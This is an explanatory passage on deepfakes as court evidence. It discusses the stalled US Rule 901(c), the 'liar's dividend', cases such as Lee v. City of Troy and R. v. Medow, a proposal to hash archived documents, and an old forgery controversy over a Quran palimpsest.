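In October, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause problems for the courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Yet neither rule seems close to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. If the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest, and it would now take at least a year longer.

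### Genuine documents that people dismiss

As more people learn about deepfakes, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Lawyers call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. Juries may believe such claims. In the study summarised by Legal Theory Blog, people were too ready to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated, although they were also too ready to accept fabricated images and audio as genuine.

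Judges already have some power to stop lawyers from exploiting this. The committee's notes mention *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a federal judge in New York set aside a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In another case, an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show the jury how easily people can fake text messages, because he had not connected this to the messages in his case.

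Canadian judges have received similar advice. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera video.

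The draft American rule has a drawback here too. Its high initial threshold protects genuine evidence from baseless attacks, but also makes a good fake harder to challenge for an opponent who cannot afford an expert. The study of 1,783 adults proposes a lower threshold, under which the opponent would need only a specific reason to suspect AI and the judge would then routinely examine the file's provenance and chain of custody. That would help someone in the position of Mendones's opponents, but it would also give more defendants like Amyda a chance to delay a trial.

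Historical documents are especially easy to dismiss because they have no digital signatures. Shapiro and Mattmann expect that once people learn to distrust unsigned files, they will more readily question everything from before digital signatures existed. They propose that AI companies, which have already collected much of the world's digitised material, record a hash of each document now. An archive could then show that its scan of a 1903 newspaper has not changed since the hash was recorded.

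They expect this to make later forgeries "instantly detectable", which is true only of altered copies of a recorded file. A letter that someone claims to have found in an attic would match no recorded hash, whether it was forged or genuine. Even a new scan of a recorded newspaper page would have a different hash from the old scan. A list of hashes can confirm that a file is old, but a file's absence from the list is only a weak argument from silence against it.

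Critics have suspected genuine manuscripts of being forged before. In 1895 the British scholar Agnes Smith Lewis bought a palimpsest, a manuscript whose first text had been scraped off so the parchment could be reused. It contained early leaves of the Quran. She published it in 1914 with Alphonse Mingana, who lived in Birmingham, and it became associated with him. Critics suggested that it was a forgery, noting that an industrial city like Birmingham had the means to make one. The manuscript was genuine, but doubts about it lasted until Fedeli traced it to Saint Catherine's Monastery in Sinai.
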